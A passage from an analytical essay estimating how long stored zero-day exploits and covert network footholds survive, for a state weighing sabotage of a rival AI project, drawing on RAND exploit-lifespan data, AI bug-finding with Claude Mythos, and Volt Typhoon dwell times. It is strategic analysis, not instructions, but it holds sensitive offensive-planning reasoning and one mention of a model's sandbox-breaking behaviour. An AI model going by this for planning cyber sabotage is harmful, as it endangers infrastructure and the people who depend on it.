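Long life had no statistically significant association with the type of flaw, the type of exploit, the operating system or whether the source code was open, though a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. A state therefore can't use these data to pick out the flaws that will last.

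The mean is less certain than the other figures because about half of the 127 exploits were still alive when the data ended, so their full lifespans are unknown. Ablon and Bogart had to extrapolate by assuming a constant death rate, which they estimated at 0.145 a year. Under that assumption, the mean life is one divided by the death rate, or 6.9 years.

The 127 exploits also exclude those that stopped working because the code was rewritten, which matter just as much to an attacker if the target runs the current version. The full stock had 21 rewrites for every 75 discoveries. If rewrites happen at a steady rate and in that proportion, the rate at which exploits stop working rises to about 0.186 a year and their mean life falls to about 5.4 years.

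Ablon and Bogart also left out the 13 immortal flaws, which would have raised the average. They excluded another seven exploits, built on flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, because nobody had recorded when the sellers found the flaws. All seven had died, at an average age of a little under a year and a half, so including them would have lowered the average.

Replacing an exploit that no longer works is fairly quick. Once BUSBY had a flaw, it took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, and 71 per cent were ready within 31 days, although one took 955. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw typically took about a month. A skilled team could therefore hope to replace a lost exploit in about two months. That is short compared with the year or more that building a whole sabotage capability seems to take, but the rival could cross the threshold in the meantime.

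### Why 5.7 per cent is not the risk for a new exploit

Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of flaws within a year. That seems hard to reconcile with a mean life of 6.9 years, because if every exploit had a 5.7 per cent chance of expiring each year, the mean life would be about 17 years.

The mean life is an average over individual exploits, each timed from the day BUSBY found the flaw, while the 5.7 per cent describes a whole stock of exploits in a typical year. Ablon explained how she and Bogart calculated the second figure in a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. At the end of each year, they worked out what share of the stock other people had published. They then removed those exploits, added new ones, and repeated the exercise a year later. The 5.7 per cent is the median of the yearly shares.

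This method gives a low number for three reasons. An exploit that joins the stock in December has little time to die before the year ends. The stock also includes exploits that died through rewrites and exploits of uncertain status, which increase the total but not the number of discoveries. And a median does not reflect how bad the worst years were. If a stock lost 0, 3, 5, 12 and 20 per cent in five successive years (again invented numbers), the median loss would be 5 per cent but the average would be 8. BUSBY's yearly losses varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

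The median share also depends on the interval. It fell to 0.87 per cent when Ablon and Bogart checked the stock every 90 days, and rose to 40 per cent when they treated all 14 years as one interval.

*Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017), an article on how the American government decides which flaws to disclose, uses 5.7 per cent as the risk that somebody else will discover a flaw within a year. RAND's own life table shows a much higher risk for a newly found flaw. Of the 127 exploits, 26 died in their first year, or about 21 per cent after adjusting for exploits with less than a year of data. A state relying on one fresh exploit should use the 21 per cent figure.

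### Higher estimates

Herr and his colleagues measured how often two parties independently find the same flaw. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7 per cent of the flaws overall. The rate was 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, 10.8 for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

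These rates are probably underestimates for the flaws in question. After a patch comes out, people have little reason to report the same flaw again, so the count effectively stops. The records also have gaps. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them. The first version of the study also counted too many duplicates, because it included some reports that Google's testing software had generated. Correcting this and other mistakes lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

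The bigger problem is that the sample includes only flaws that somebody chose to report. People who look for flaws to earn rewards may search in different places from people who build weapons. Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that he did not think duplicate reports to reward programmes were representative of the exploits attackers use.

Herr and colleagues call the gap between their results and RAND's figure of just under 6 per cent striking. The gap looks much smaller when their results are compared with the 21 per cent of RAND's exploits that died in their first year. The two studies count different events, since RAND looked for secret flaws that became public and Herr's team looked for flaws that two parties reported. But they don't support the idea that RAND's exploits were especially safe from discovery.

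RAND's sample is limited because it comes from a single group, BUSBY, which withheld 20 to 30 of its newest exploits as too sensitive. Jason Healey objected in The Intercept that RAND had compared BUSBY's stock with public disclosures, when it should have compared it with the secret stocks of other exploit sellers. Overlap with secret stocks matters a great deal to a government deciding whether its own citizens are at risk, but less to a saboteur, whose exploit still works if a third country secretly has it too. However, if the target's own government has secretly found the flaw, it could protect the AI project without a public patch or security notice, and the saboteur would wrongly believe the exploit still worked.

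RAND's study also doesn't cover theft, as Clary points out, although theft is how EternalBlue leaked. The Shadow Brokers' leak showed part of a state's own stock of flaws. Other people had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and his colleagues rightly warn against concluding much from five cases.

The shortest estimate comes from a seller, Logan Brown, the head of Exodus Intelligence. He told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that in his experience exploits lasted closer to one year on average, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three years. He published no data, and the maximum can't be right for everybody, because 62 of RAND's exploits were still usable after three years.

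Brown's company may also have an unusual view of the market. Ablon and Bogart mention that Exodus announced in February 2016 that it would keep the flaws in its customer feed for only 90 days before telling the maker. Flaws that the seller itself reports will expire quickly. However, the seven dead exploits that BUSBY had built on purchased flaws lasted about as long as Brown would expect. Brown also argued that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years, and RAND's data, which go back to 2002, would be slow to reflect that.

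RAND's first-year survival rate of 79 per cent seems the best historical baseline for a single exploit, because it comes from exploits that a seller built and needs no extrapolation. Today it is more likely too high than too low, since it excludes rewrites and predates AI systems that search code for flaws at scale.

### Weapons that need several exploits

Reaching equipment deep inside a guarded network can take a chain of exploits. An attacker might need one to get in from outside, another to gain administrator privileges, and two more to cross into the network that controls the machinery. The whole weapon fails if any one of these exploits fails.

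An exploit with a constant death rate and a mean life of *m* years survives for *t* years with probability exp(−*t*/*m*). If a chain needs *n* such exploits and they die independently, their survival probabilities multiply, so the chain survives for *t* years with probability exp(−*nt*/*m*) and has a mean life of *m*/*n*. If the mean life of one exploit is assumed to be 6.9 years, its chance of lasting a year is 0.87. A chain of four has a 0.56 chance of lasting a year and a mean life of about 1.7 years.

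BUSBY's stock allows a weak check on this. Ablon and Bogart put six exploits that chained several flaws, plus one miscellaneous case, in a separate group. That group had a mean life of 3.9 years, not far from the 3.45 that the formula predicts for chains of two flaws. But with only seven cases, the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 9.4 years, so the data would also fit many other formulas.

A constant death rate is only an approximation. Ablon and Bogart found no strong evidence against it, but their constant-rate curve overestimates survival in the first two years. More exploits died in the first year than the curve predicts, and those that survived that year then died at a lower rate. The table shows the effect of this difference and of other assumed lifetimes. Every row assumes that the exploits die independently.

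| Assumption | One exploit lasts the year | All four last the year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, mean life 6.9 years | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| RAND's observed survival, new exploits | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| RAND's observed survival, exploits already a year old | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Constant rate with rewrites included, mean life 5.4 years | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Constant rate, Brown's mean life of one year | 0.37 | 0.02 |

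A state with four new exploits should therefore expect worse than 0.56, while a state whose exploits have already lasted a year can expect somewhat better. If Brown is right, a chain of four exploits is practically useless as a standing threat unless the state keeps replacing them.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. After analysts caught attackers using a flaw in the way Windows handles fonts, many researchers looked for similar flaws and, according to Ablon and Bogart, essentially eliminated the whole class. In BUSBY's stock, 24 exploits relied on flaws very close in the code to other flaws, and patches had made 13 of them unusable. Three of BUSBY's exploits relied on the same flaw, but nobody realised this until the public notice came out, even though the same analyst had found all three.

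A chain of exploits is more likely to survive if its exploits tend to fail together, because the first failure breaks the chain and further failures that week make no difference. If each exploit has a mean life of 6.9 years and all four always failed together, the chain would have a 0.87 chance of surviving the year, the same as a single exploit. If they only tend to fail together, the chance is between 0.56 and 0.87.

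Spares help less if they tend to fail together with the exploits they back up. If the state holds one spare for each of the four exploits, and all eight fail independently, each pair has a 0.98 chance of still containing a working exploit after a year. The chance that the whole chain still works then rises from 0.56 to 0.93. If each spare always fails at the same time as the exploit it backs up, that chance stays at 0.56. Ablon and Bogart suggest that a few spares may be enough, given how long exploits last. That is true only if the spares rely on unrelated flaws, and BUSBY didn't always know when its own exploits shared a flaw.

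## What AI bug-finding does to stored exploits

RAND's data on how long exploits last end in 2016, when people still found most flaws. In 2026 AI models began finding thousands of them. Someone else may now use a model to find the flaws behind a state's stored exploits and get them patched, but the state can also use AI to make new exploits faster. A state with a leading model may gain about as much as it loses. It can't be sure, because there seems to be no published measurement of how much sooner stored exploits now stop working.

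### What Anthropic reported

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at computer security. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to it through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before others had a similar model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

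Their best-known example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and an attacker could have used it to crash OpenBSD machines over a network. Anthropic's staff ran the model on the OpenBSD code about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

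Mythos Preview also wrote exploits far more reliably than its predecessors. In several hundred attempts, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already patched those flaws, and the exploits ran against the engine rather than the whole browser. But in another case the model chained four vulnerabilities to get through the defences of both a browser and the operating system. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning, whereas the exploit developers in RAND's study needed a median of 22 days.

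By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes running totals for that work. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shared some of the May figures with a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

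| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the company's models produced, before anyone checked them, so some are not real flaws. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009.

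### What outsiders made of it

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the project since April and is unimpressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on the dashboard. The ledger probably lags, since Garrity traced 442 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. Those 442 are still only about 0.5 per cent of the CVE entries published in 2026 up to then.

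Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also doubts that the findings are as severe as Anthropic suggests. Carlini and colleagues said that the experts they hired agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Garrity looked instead at findings that the software's own maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of these high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. A flaw that maintainers consider minor is less likely to be useful in a weapon.

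Reports that no human has checked do even worse. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its models' findings straight to maintainers. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had published 34 of the reports they received. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. If he is right about Mythos, a state with a secret stock of exploits has more to worry about, because more people could find the flaws those exploits rely on. Garrity agrees that AI is an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities.

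### Faster removal and faster replacement

Defenders can use AI to find and patch a flaw that a state has been saving. They can also disable flaws without finding them first, by cutting off access to the code that contains them. In a study of 25 open-source projects, Anthropic used Claude to look for code that was needlessly exposed to outsiders. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes the result for OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines. Its developers changed version 10.6 so that people who have not logged in can no longer reach about 20 per cent of the code. Any secret exploit that relied on that access has presumably stopped working.

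But attackers can use the same kind of model to find replacements. On 11 May, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication (Federal News Network, *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring*, 2026). In November, the group found an exposed server holding tools built to research flaws and turn them into weapons (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*).

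States are apparently doing this too. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* says the agency was using Mythos offensively even while the US government fought Anthropic in court. The same agency had kept EternalBlue secret for its own use. The report is second-hand and doesn't say what the agency achieved.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Anthropic says the institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of its ranges from start to finish. So the model can work its way through a simulated network as well as write exploits. The tests don't measure how well it would do in a real network whose owner expects an attack.

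An attacker using AI may need only a rough hint to find a new flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an unpatched flaw was about, and whose AI agents used that to find it before the public patch came out. A state that watches open-source developers closely could find flaws the same way. These flaws would not stay usable for long, but a state that is ready to strike needs them only briefly.

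### Few flaws or many

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how many exploitable flaws a program has. Suppose it has 100, a state holds an exploit for one of them, and defenders find and fix 50 at random. The state has an even chance of losing its exploit, and it has at most 50 flaws left to search for. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the exploit has a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the same 50 patches, which hardly reduce the supply of replacements.

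For now, new AI searches seem to keep finding bugs that earlier ones missed. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, says it reproduced Mythos's findings in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and in the video software FFmpeg, and then found 12 more zero-days in the same code. Xint has an obvious commercial interest in this claim, but Mozilla's experience supports it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. He added that Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 had, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November.

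Grinstead's remark also suggests that the number of flaws someone can find depends on the model they use. Firefox might have seemed nearly free of flaws to someone with the older model while still containing many that someone with the new one could find. A state that needs a replacement exploit in software the defender has already searched with a good model may therefore need a better model than the defender's.

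### Whether AI finds the flaws that states hold

Even if defenders found thousands of flaws, a state could keep its stored exploits if they relied on different kinds of flaw. Outsiders can't check this directly, because nobody publishes a list of what the NSA or its Chinese counterparts hold, but the indirect evidence mostly suggests that different searchers find many of the same flaws.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of 1,829 that others had already published. This figure probably overstates the risk to a secret exploit, because a model may have read about published flaws during training, as Carlini and colleagues warn about tests of this kind. Published flaws may also be easier to find than those a state has kept secret for years, since somebody has already found and reported them.

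Anthropic also says that an unnamed security firm tested Mythos 5.2 against other leading models and found that one in six of the bugs Mythos confirmed were missed by every other model. Anthropic presents this as a strength, but it also means that at least one other model found each of the remaining five in six. If the figure is right, different models find many of the same bugs, and a state that uses AI to find new exploits should expect other people's AI to find them too.

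Different people and companies are already finding the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which a maintainer had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. In one example from VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped from two to about 1,650, more than a fifth of all entries. Garrity thinks this happened because findings sat in a queue while other people found and fixed the same flaws. He may be right, but Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the jump may mostly reflect a change in bookkeeping. Some duplicates could also be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

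However, of the 442 catalogued flaws that Garrity credits to Anthropic, he knows of only two that attackers have exploited. If Anthropic were finding many flaws that hackers and intelligence agencies were using, one might expect more signs of exploitation. This is weak evidence, though, because a flaw that a state is saving shows no signs of use, and careful users are hard to catch.

### How quickly patches reach the target

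As EternalBlue showed, an exploit can keep working after its flaw is discovered. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the open-source flaws it had reported by November, and it notes that a released patch may not be widely installed. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the bugs already patched, which at the time were 75 of 530.

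Commercial software makers with spare staff do better at patching, as Mozilla did with its 271 fixes. Anthropic says companies using Claude to check their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes their speed to not having to wait for volunteers.

Bug-finders are now trying to speed up fixes by publishing flaws sooner. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, says that for reports from January 2027 onwards, the company will make serious flaws public 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Both say AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline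 drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) points out that Anthropic was still holding reports of flaws that had passed the old 90-day limit, which suggests that not everyone can meet a 30-day one.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up" under the pressure, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. If they do, more flaws will become public before a patch exists. A saboteur's exploit for one of these flaws would still work against many owners. But the flaw would no longer be secret, so a rich AI project could block the exploit by switching off the affected feature or isolating the machines.

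Anthropic will agree a timetable with the maker, instead of applying its usual deadlines, for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. This exception may cover a data centre's power and cooling equipment, where flaws may last longest anyway.

Once a patch is out, system owners have less and less time to install it before somebody exploits the flaw. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* says that AI models are very good at working out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes. That makes old flaws easier to exploit against targets that are slow to install patches, and gives an AI project another reason to install them quickly.

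### Who has the strongest model

A saboteur would prefer to be the only one with an AI model that is good at finding bugs. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, describes cyber operations as a race between attackers who know of a problem and defenders who have to find it, fix it and distribute the fix. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he says that if only the attacker knows about the problem, "it's pretty open season".

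That advantage doesn't seem to last long. According to Semafor, the best open-source models are less than a year behind the leading ones. Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but blocks requests to write exploits. Organisations can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos.

The more awkward problem for a saboteur is that its target is an AI developer. A project close to an intelligence recursion would probably have an unreleased model better than any available to outsiders, and could use it to improve its own defences. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scans underpin much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. Models can also search software that outsiders never see. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that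 testing of Mythos revealed flaws in secret US government systems.

A developer that finds a flaw with AI could quietly fix its own copy of the software without the saboteur noticing. Stored exploits may therefore stop working soonest, and least visibly, against the kind of target that MAIM is about.

A major power with large AI projects of its own would be better placed than most, since it might have a model nearly as good. But if one new version can double the number of flaws found, a country even a few months behind could be searching code that a better model has already searched.

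### The four-exploit chain again

None of this shows how much AI has raised the rate at which stored exploits stop working. Anthropic says that it is "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but doesn't say how much higher. The closest available measures are counts of flaws found. ITPro reports, from VulnCheck's data, that the number of vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 has passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Several of Anthropic's partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

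These counts would translate directly into death rates for stored exploits if defenders picked flaws at random from the same pool that states draw on and patched them at the same rate as before. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. The counts still make a threefold or tenfold increase in death rates worth considering, but both multipliers are assumptions.

The table applies them to a chain of four exploits that fail independently at a constant rate. The first row uses RAND's mean life of 6.9 years for one exploit, and the others divide that by three and by ten. The last two columns give the share of time that all four exploits work if the state replaces each one after it fails, taking two months in one column and six days in the other. Two months is roughly how long RAND's evidence suggests it takes to find a flaw and write an exploit by hand. Six days, a tenth of that, is an assumption.

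| Assumed death rate | One exploit lasts the year | All four last the year | All four work, two-month replacement | All four work, six-day replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's rate | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Three times higher | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Ten times higher | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

A chain of four exploits that a state builds and leaves alone for a year has less than a one in five chance of surviving if the exploits' death rate triples, and is practically certain to fail if the rate rises tenfold. The chain's mean life drops from about 21 months to seven months in the first case and two months in the second.

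A state that keeps replacing its exploits does much better. If an exploit has a mean life of *m* and takes *r* to replace, it works for a fraction *m*/(*m* + *r*) of the time, and a chain of four independent exploits works for that fraction raised to the fourth power. Only the ratio of *r* to *m* matters, so if exploits fail ten times as fast and the state replaces them ten times as fast, the chain still works 91 per cent of the time.

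That assumes the state notices at once when an exploit stops working, but it may not notice if an AI laboratory privately fixes the flaw in its own systems. It also assumes that there is always another suitable flaw to find. Six days may be optimistic even if a model writes the new exploit overnight, because somebody still has to test it with the other three exploits and the rest of the weapon.

### Should holders spend their stock now?

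If stored exploits will soon stop working, their owners might prefer to use them now. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post written shortly after the Mythos announcement, makes this argument. Its author, who claims no substantial background in cybersecurity, worries that Project Glasswing gives intelligence agencies and hackers a short window to use their exploits before defenders patch the underlying flaws, making the present especially dangerous.

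The author also gives three reasons the argument could be wrong. The flaws Mythos finds may not overlap much with the most valuable ones people have found. An exploit may be worth so much more on an important occasion that it makes sense to wait, even at the risk of losing it. And an agency that expects to have its own AI tools soon may care less about its current stock, and so feel less urgency about using it up. The author questions the timing too, since anyone who had watched AI models improve at hacking could have seen this coming and started earlier.

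The point about overlap looks weaker now than it did in April, because different searchers have often found the same flaws. However, nobody has compared those flaws with the ones a state actually holds.

Suppose that the important day is exactly a year away and that the state can use its chain only once. At RAND's death rate, waiting makes sense only if using the chain then is worth at least 1.8 times as much as using it now. If the death rate triples, the later use has to be worth 5.7 times as much, and if it rises tenfold, about 330 times. Stopping a rival's intelligence recursion might be worth 5.7 times as much as an ordinary piece of espionage. Whether it is worth 330 times as much depends on how seriously the state takes MAIM's premises and on how likely it thinks that day is to come.

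The argument from better tools seems the strongest of the three, at least for a major power. A state that can write a new exploit in a week loses little when an old one stops working, so it has little reason to rush to use the ones it has. A state without a good AI model can't easily replace what it loses. If anyone rushes to use stored exploits, it will probably be the states and criminal groups that are falling behind in AI.

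A state can also use an exploit without breaking anything. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, thinks that a state with a model like Mythos would probably want to use it for spying and for getting into networks in advance. "You want to go in, set up a persistent, quiet presence", he told ChinaTalk. This uses up the exploit but gives the state a foothold that may survive the patch. A state that fears a vulnerability will soon be patched can therefore use it now to set up another way in.

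This kind of spending fits MAIM much better than an early attack would. A state that sabotages a rival's project merely because its own exploits are about to expire is punishing the rival for something the rival hasn't done yet, and then has less left to threaten it with.

### From a store of exploits to making them on demand

For software that attackers can obtain and study, the ability to make new exploits does seem to be replacing large stores of old ones. An attacker whose model can write an exploit overnight has less need for one from last year, which is also less likely to still work now that other people have such models. Governments will have to rethink which exploits they keep, and Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the number of vulnerabilities AI will find requires the US government to change how it decides which flaws to retain for offensive operations.

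The change is not complete, and a sensible state would keep some exploits ready. A recursion might take only weeks, and a search for flaws may find nothing, especially in software that a stronger model has already searched. A state that makes exploits on demand also needs access to the model at the time, which it may not have if the model belongs to a private company it is fighting in court or to the project it wants to sabotage. The most likely arrangement is a small stock that the state constantly tests and replaces, with a team and a model able to produce more.

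Producing exploits on demand shortens only part of the lead time. In the earlier illustration, gaining access to the target and studying it from inside took nine of the 18 months. AI may speed up that work too, as the institute's ranges suggest, but a model can't study a guarded network from inside until the attacker has entered it. For a state that wants to be able to act within days of the threshold, obtaining exploits is becoming less of a constraint than using them to gain a foothold.

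## How long covert access to a network survives

An exploit needs to work only once if the attacker uses it to set up a lasting foothold, because patching the flaw later doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the spies it investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for a median of 122 days. If defenders found such intruders at a constant rate, about one in eight would still be undetected after a year. Chinese hackers have kept access to some American networks for at least five years, but a saboteur should expect to lose it much sooner at a well-defended AI company.

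### How access outlives the exploit

Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government says works for the Chinese state, kept its access for at least five years. China denies hacking American infrastructure. According to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, the group usually breaks in through a flaw in a device at the edge of the network, such as a firewall, and then steals administrators' passwords. After that, it logs in as an administrator would and no longer needs the flaw.

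Covert access to a network can end when defenders detect it or replace the compromised machine. It can also end when staff change the stolen passwords, perhaps without suspecting anything, or when another victim finds the same attacker and warns others what to look for.

Volt Typhoon's five years of access required upkeep, since the group deals with changed passwords by stealing them again. CISA found that the group had probably copied one victim's password database from three servers over four years, and had copied another victim's twice in nine months.

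Other attackers hide where owners seldom look. American and Canadian agencies say Chinese state hackers use BRICKSTORM, a backdoor, or program that lets an intruder return at will. The hackers install it on network appliances and on the systems that manage virtual machines, which often can't run ordinary security software. Kutscher reports that it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up.

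### What the dwell-time figures measure

Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its detection. Since 2010, Mandiant has published the median dwell time for the cases it investigates. The median was 416 days in 2011 (CIO, *Firms detect breaches sooner, but attackers have gotten nastier*) and 146 days in 2015 (SANS Internet Storm Center, *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report*). It had fallen to 10 days by 2023, then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025. Mandiant (2025) says the 2024 increase was the first in the series.

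The kinds of intrusion in the sample have changed, so the drop from five months to two weeks does not necessarily mean that covert access now ends that much sooner. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money, so they have to announce themselves. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a median of only five days for intrusions that the attackers themselves revealed in 2024.

Ransomware can lower the median time that intruders stay hidden, even if defenders get no better at catching spies. Suppose five spies stay hidden for 60, 90, 120, 200 and 400 days, a median of 120 days. If investigators add four ransomware attacks that each lasted less than a week, the median drops to 60 days.

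Ransomware can't explain the whole difference between 14 days and 122. It made up 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security. Even if those were the 13 shortest intrusions in every hundred, removing them would only move the median from about the 50th shortest to the 57th. Many of the remaining intrusions must also have been short, and other criminals with no reason to wait presumably carried out many of them. Mandiant classed 41 per cent of the groups it observed in 2025 as financially motivated and only 16 per cent as espionage groups.

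The 122-day median for espionage is the better starting point for estimating how long a saboteur would go undetected, because a saboteur also wants to stay hidden. It isn't far below the 146 days that Mandiant reported for intrusions of all kinds in 2015. The time that spies go undetected may have fallen much less than the figures for all intrusions suggest.

Even this figure leaves out the intrusions that nobody has found, and those may be the longest. The chair of a 2024 U.S. House hearing said that the full extent of Volt Typhoon's campaign was unknown, partly because the hackers had designed it to avoid detection. Investigators may also be unable to tell when a known intrusion began. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so after a year they may have no record of how the intruder got in.

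Mandiant's sample also misses some of the shortest intrusions. Charles Carmakal, a vice-president at the firm, told CIO in 2016 that breaches a company finds itself and shuts down within days don't appear in the statistics. Undiscovered intrusions matter most for judging how long a skilled attacker can last, and those shut down quickly matter most for judging how well a capable defender can do. A plan to sabotage an AI company involves both a skilled attacker and a capable defender, so the errors from omitting these cases don't cancel out.

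Dwell time also only approximates how long access lasts. An attacker can lose access before being detected, for example when staff replace a machine, and can keep it for a while after detection if the defenders choose to watch.

### Volt Typhoon and the Littleton utility

CISA and its partners said in February 2024 that they had seen signs of Volt Typhoon keeping access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water systems. Once the group had passwords, it did little except study the networks, and its behaviour didn't fit ordinary intelligence collection. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. This is the closest public parallel to a state holding access to an AI project's network in reserve for sabotage.

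Much of this access was to office networks, however, and an intruder there must still reach other systems before it can damage equipment. In one case the group had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. CISA warned that such access could let the group interfere with heating and cooling in server rooms, among other things.

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which supplies two small towns in Massachusetts, was the only utility to speak publicly about such an intrusion to CBS News for *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. In November 2023 the FBI told its general manager, Nick Lawler, by phone that it was one of about 200 victims. He thought the call was a scam. He later told Lyons, a journalist at The Register, that he swore at the agent, hung up and called the local FBI office, where the same agent answered.

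The hackers had entered through a flaw in a firewall. The firewall's maker had released a patch in December 2022, but the contractor who looked after Littleton's network still hadn't installed it in August 2023. TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* dates the intrusion from February to November 2023, so the hackers apparently got in a couple of months after the patch came out. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives the intrusion's length as 300 days.

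The Littleton utility happened to have recently begun installing network sensors from Dragos, an industrial security company, through a government-funded programme. According to the American Public Power Association, the sensors helped to confirm where the intruders had been. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* (2025) says its analysts found them moving around near the systems that run physical equipment. Dragos has an interest in this story because it sells the sensors, but Lawler also credits the sensors.

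Getting the hackers out took longer than finding them. Federal investigators asked Littleton to leave the hole open so they could watch the intruders, who stayed until about a week before Christmas. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch to avoid copying over a hidden backdoor. The following August, government testers spent three weeks trying to break in. Tim Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told CBS News that removing an intruder takes much more effort than keeping one out.

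For the last month that the hackers had access, their victim knew about it and could have cut it off. A state in the hackers' position might count such access as part of its arsenal and threaten a rival with it, even though the rival could end it at any moment.

### BRICKSTORM

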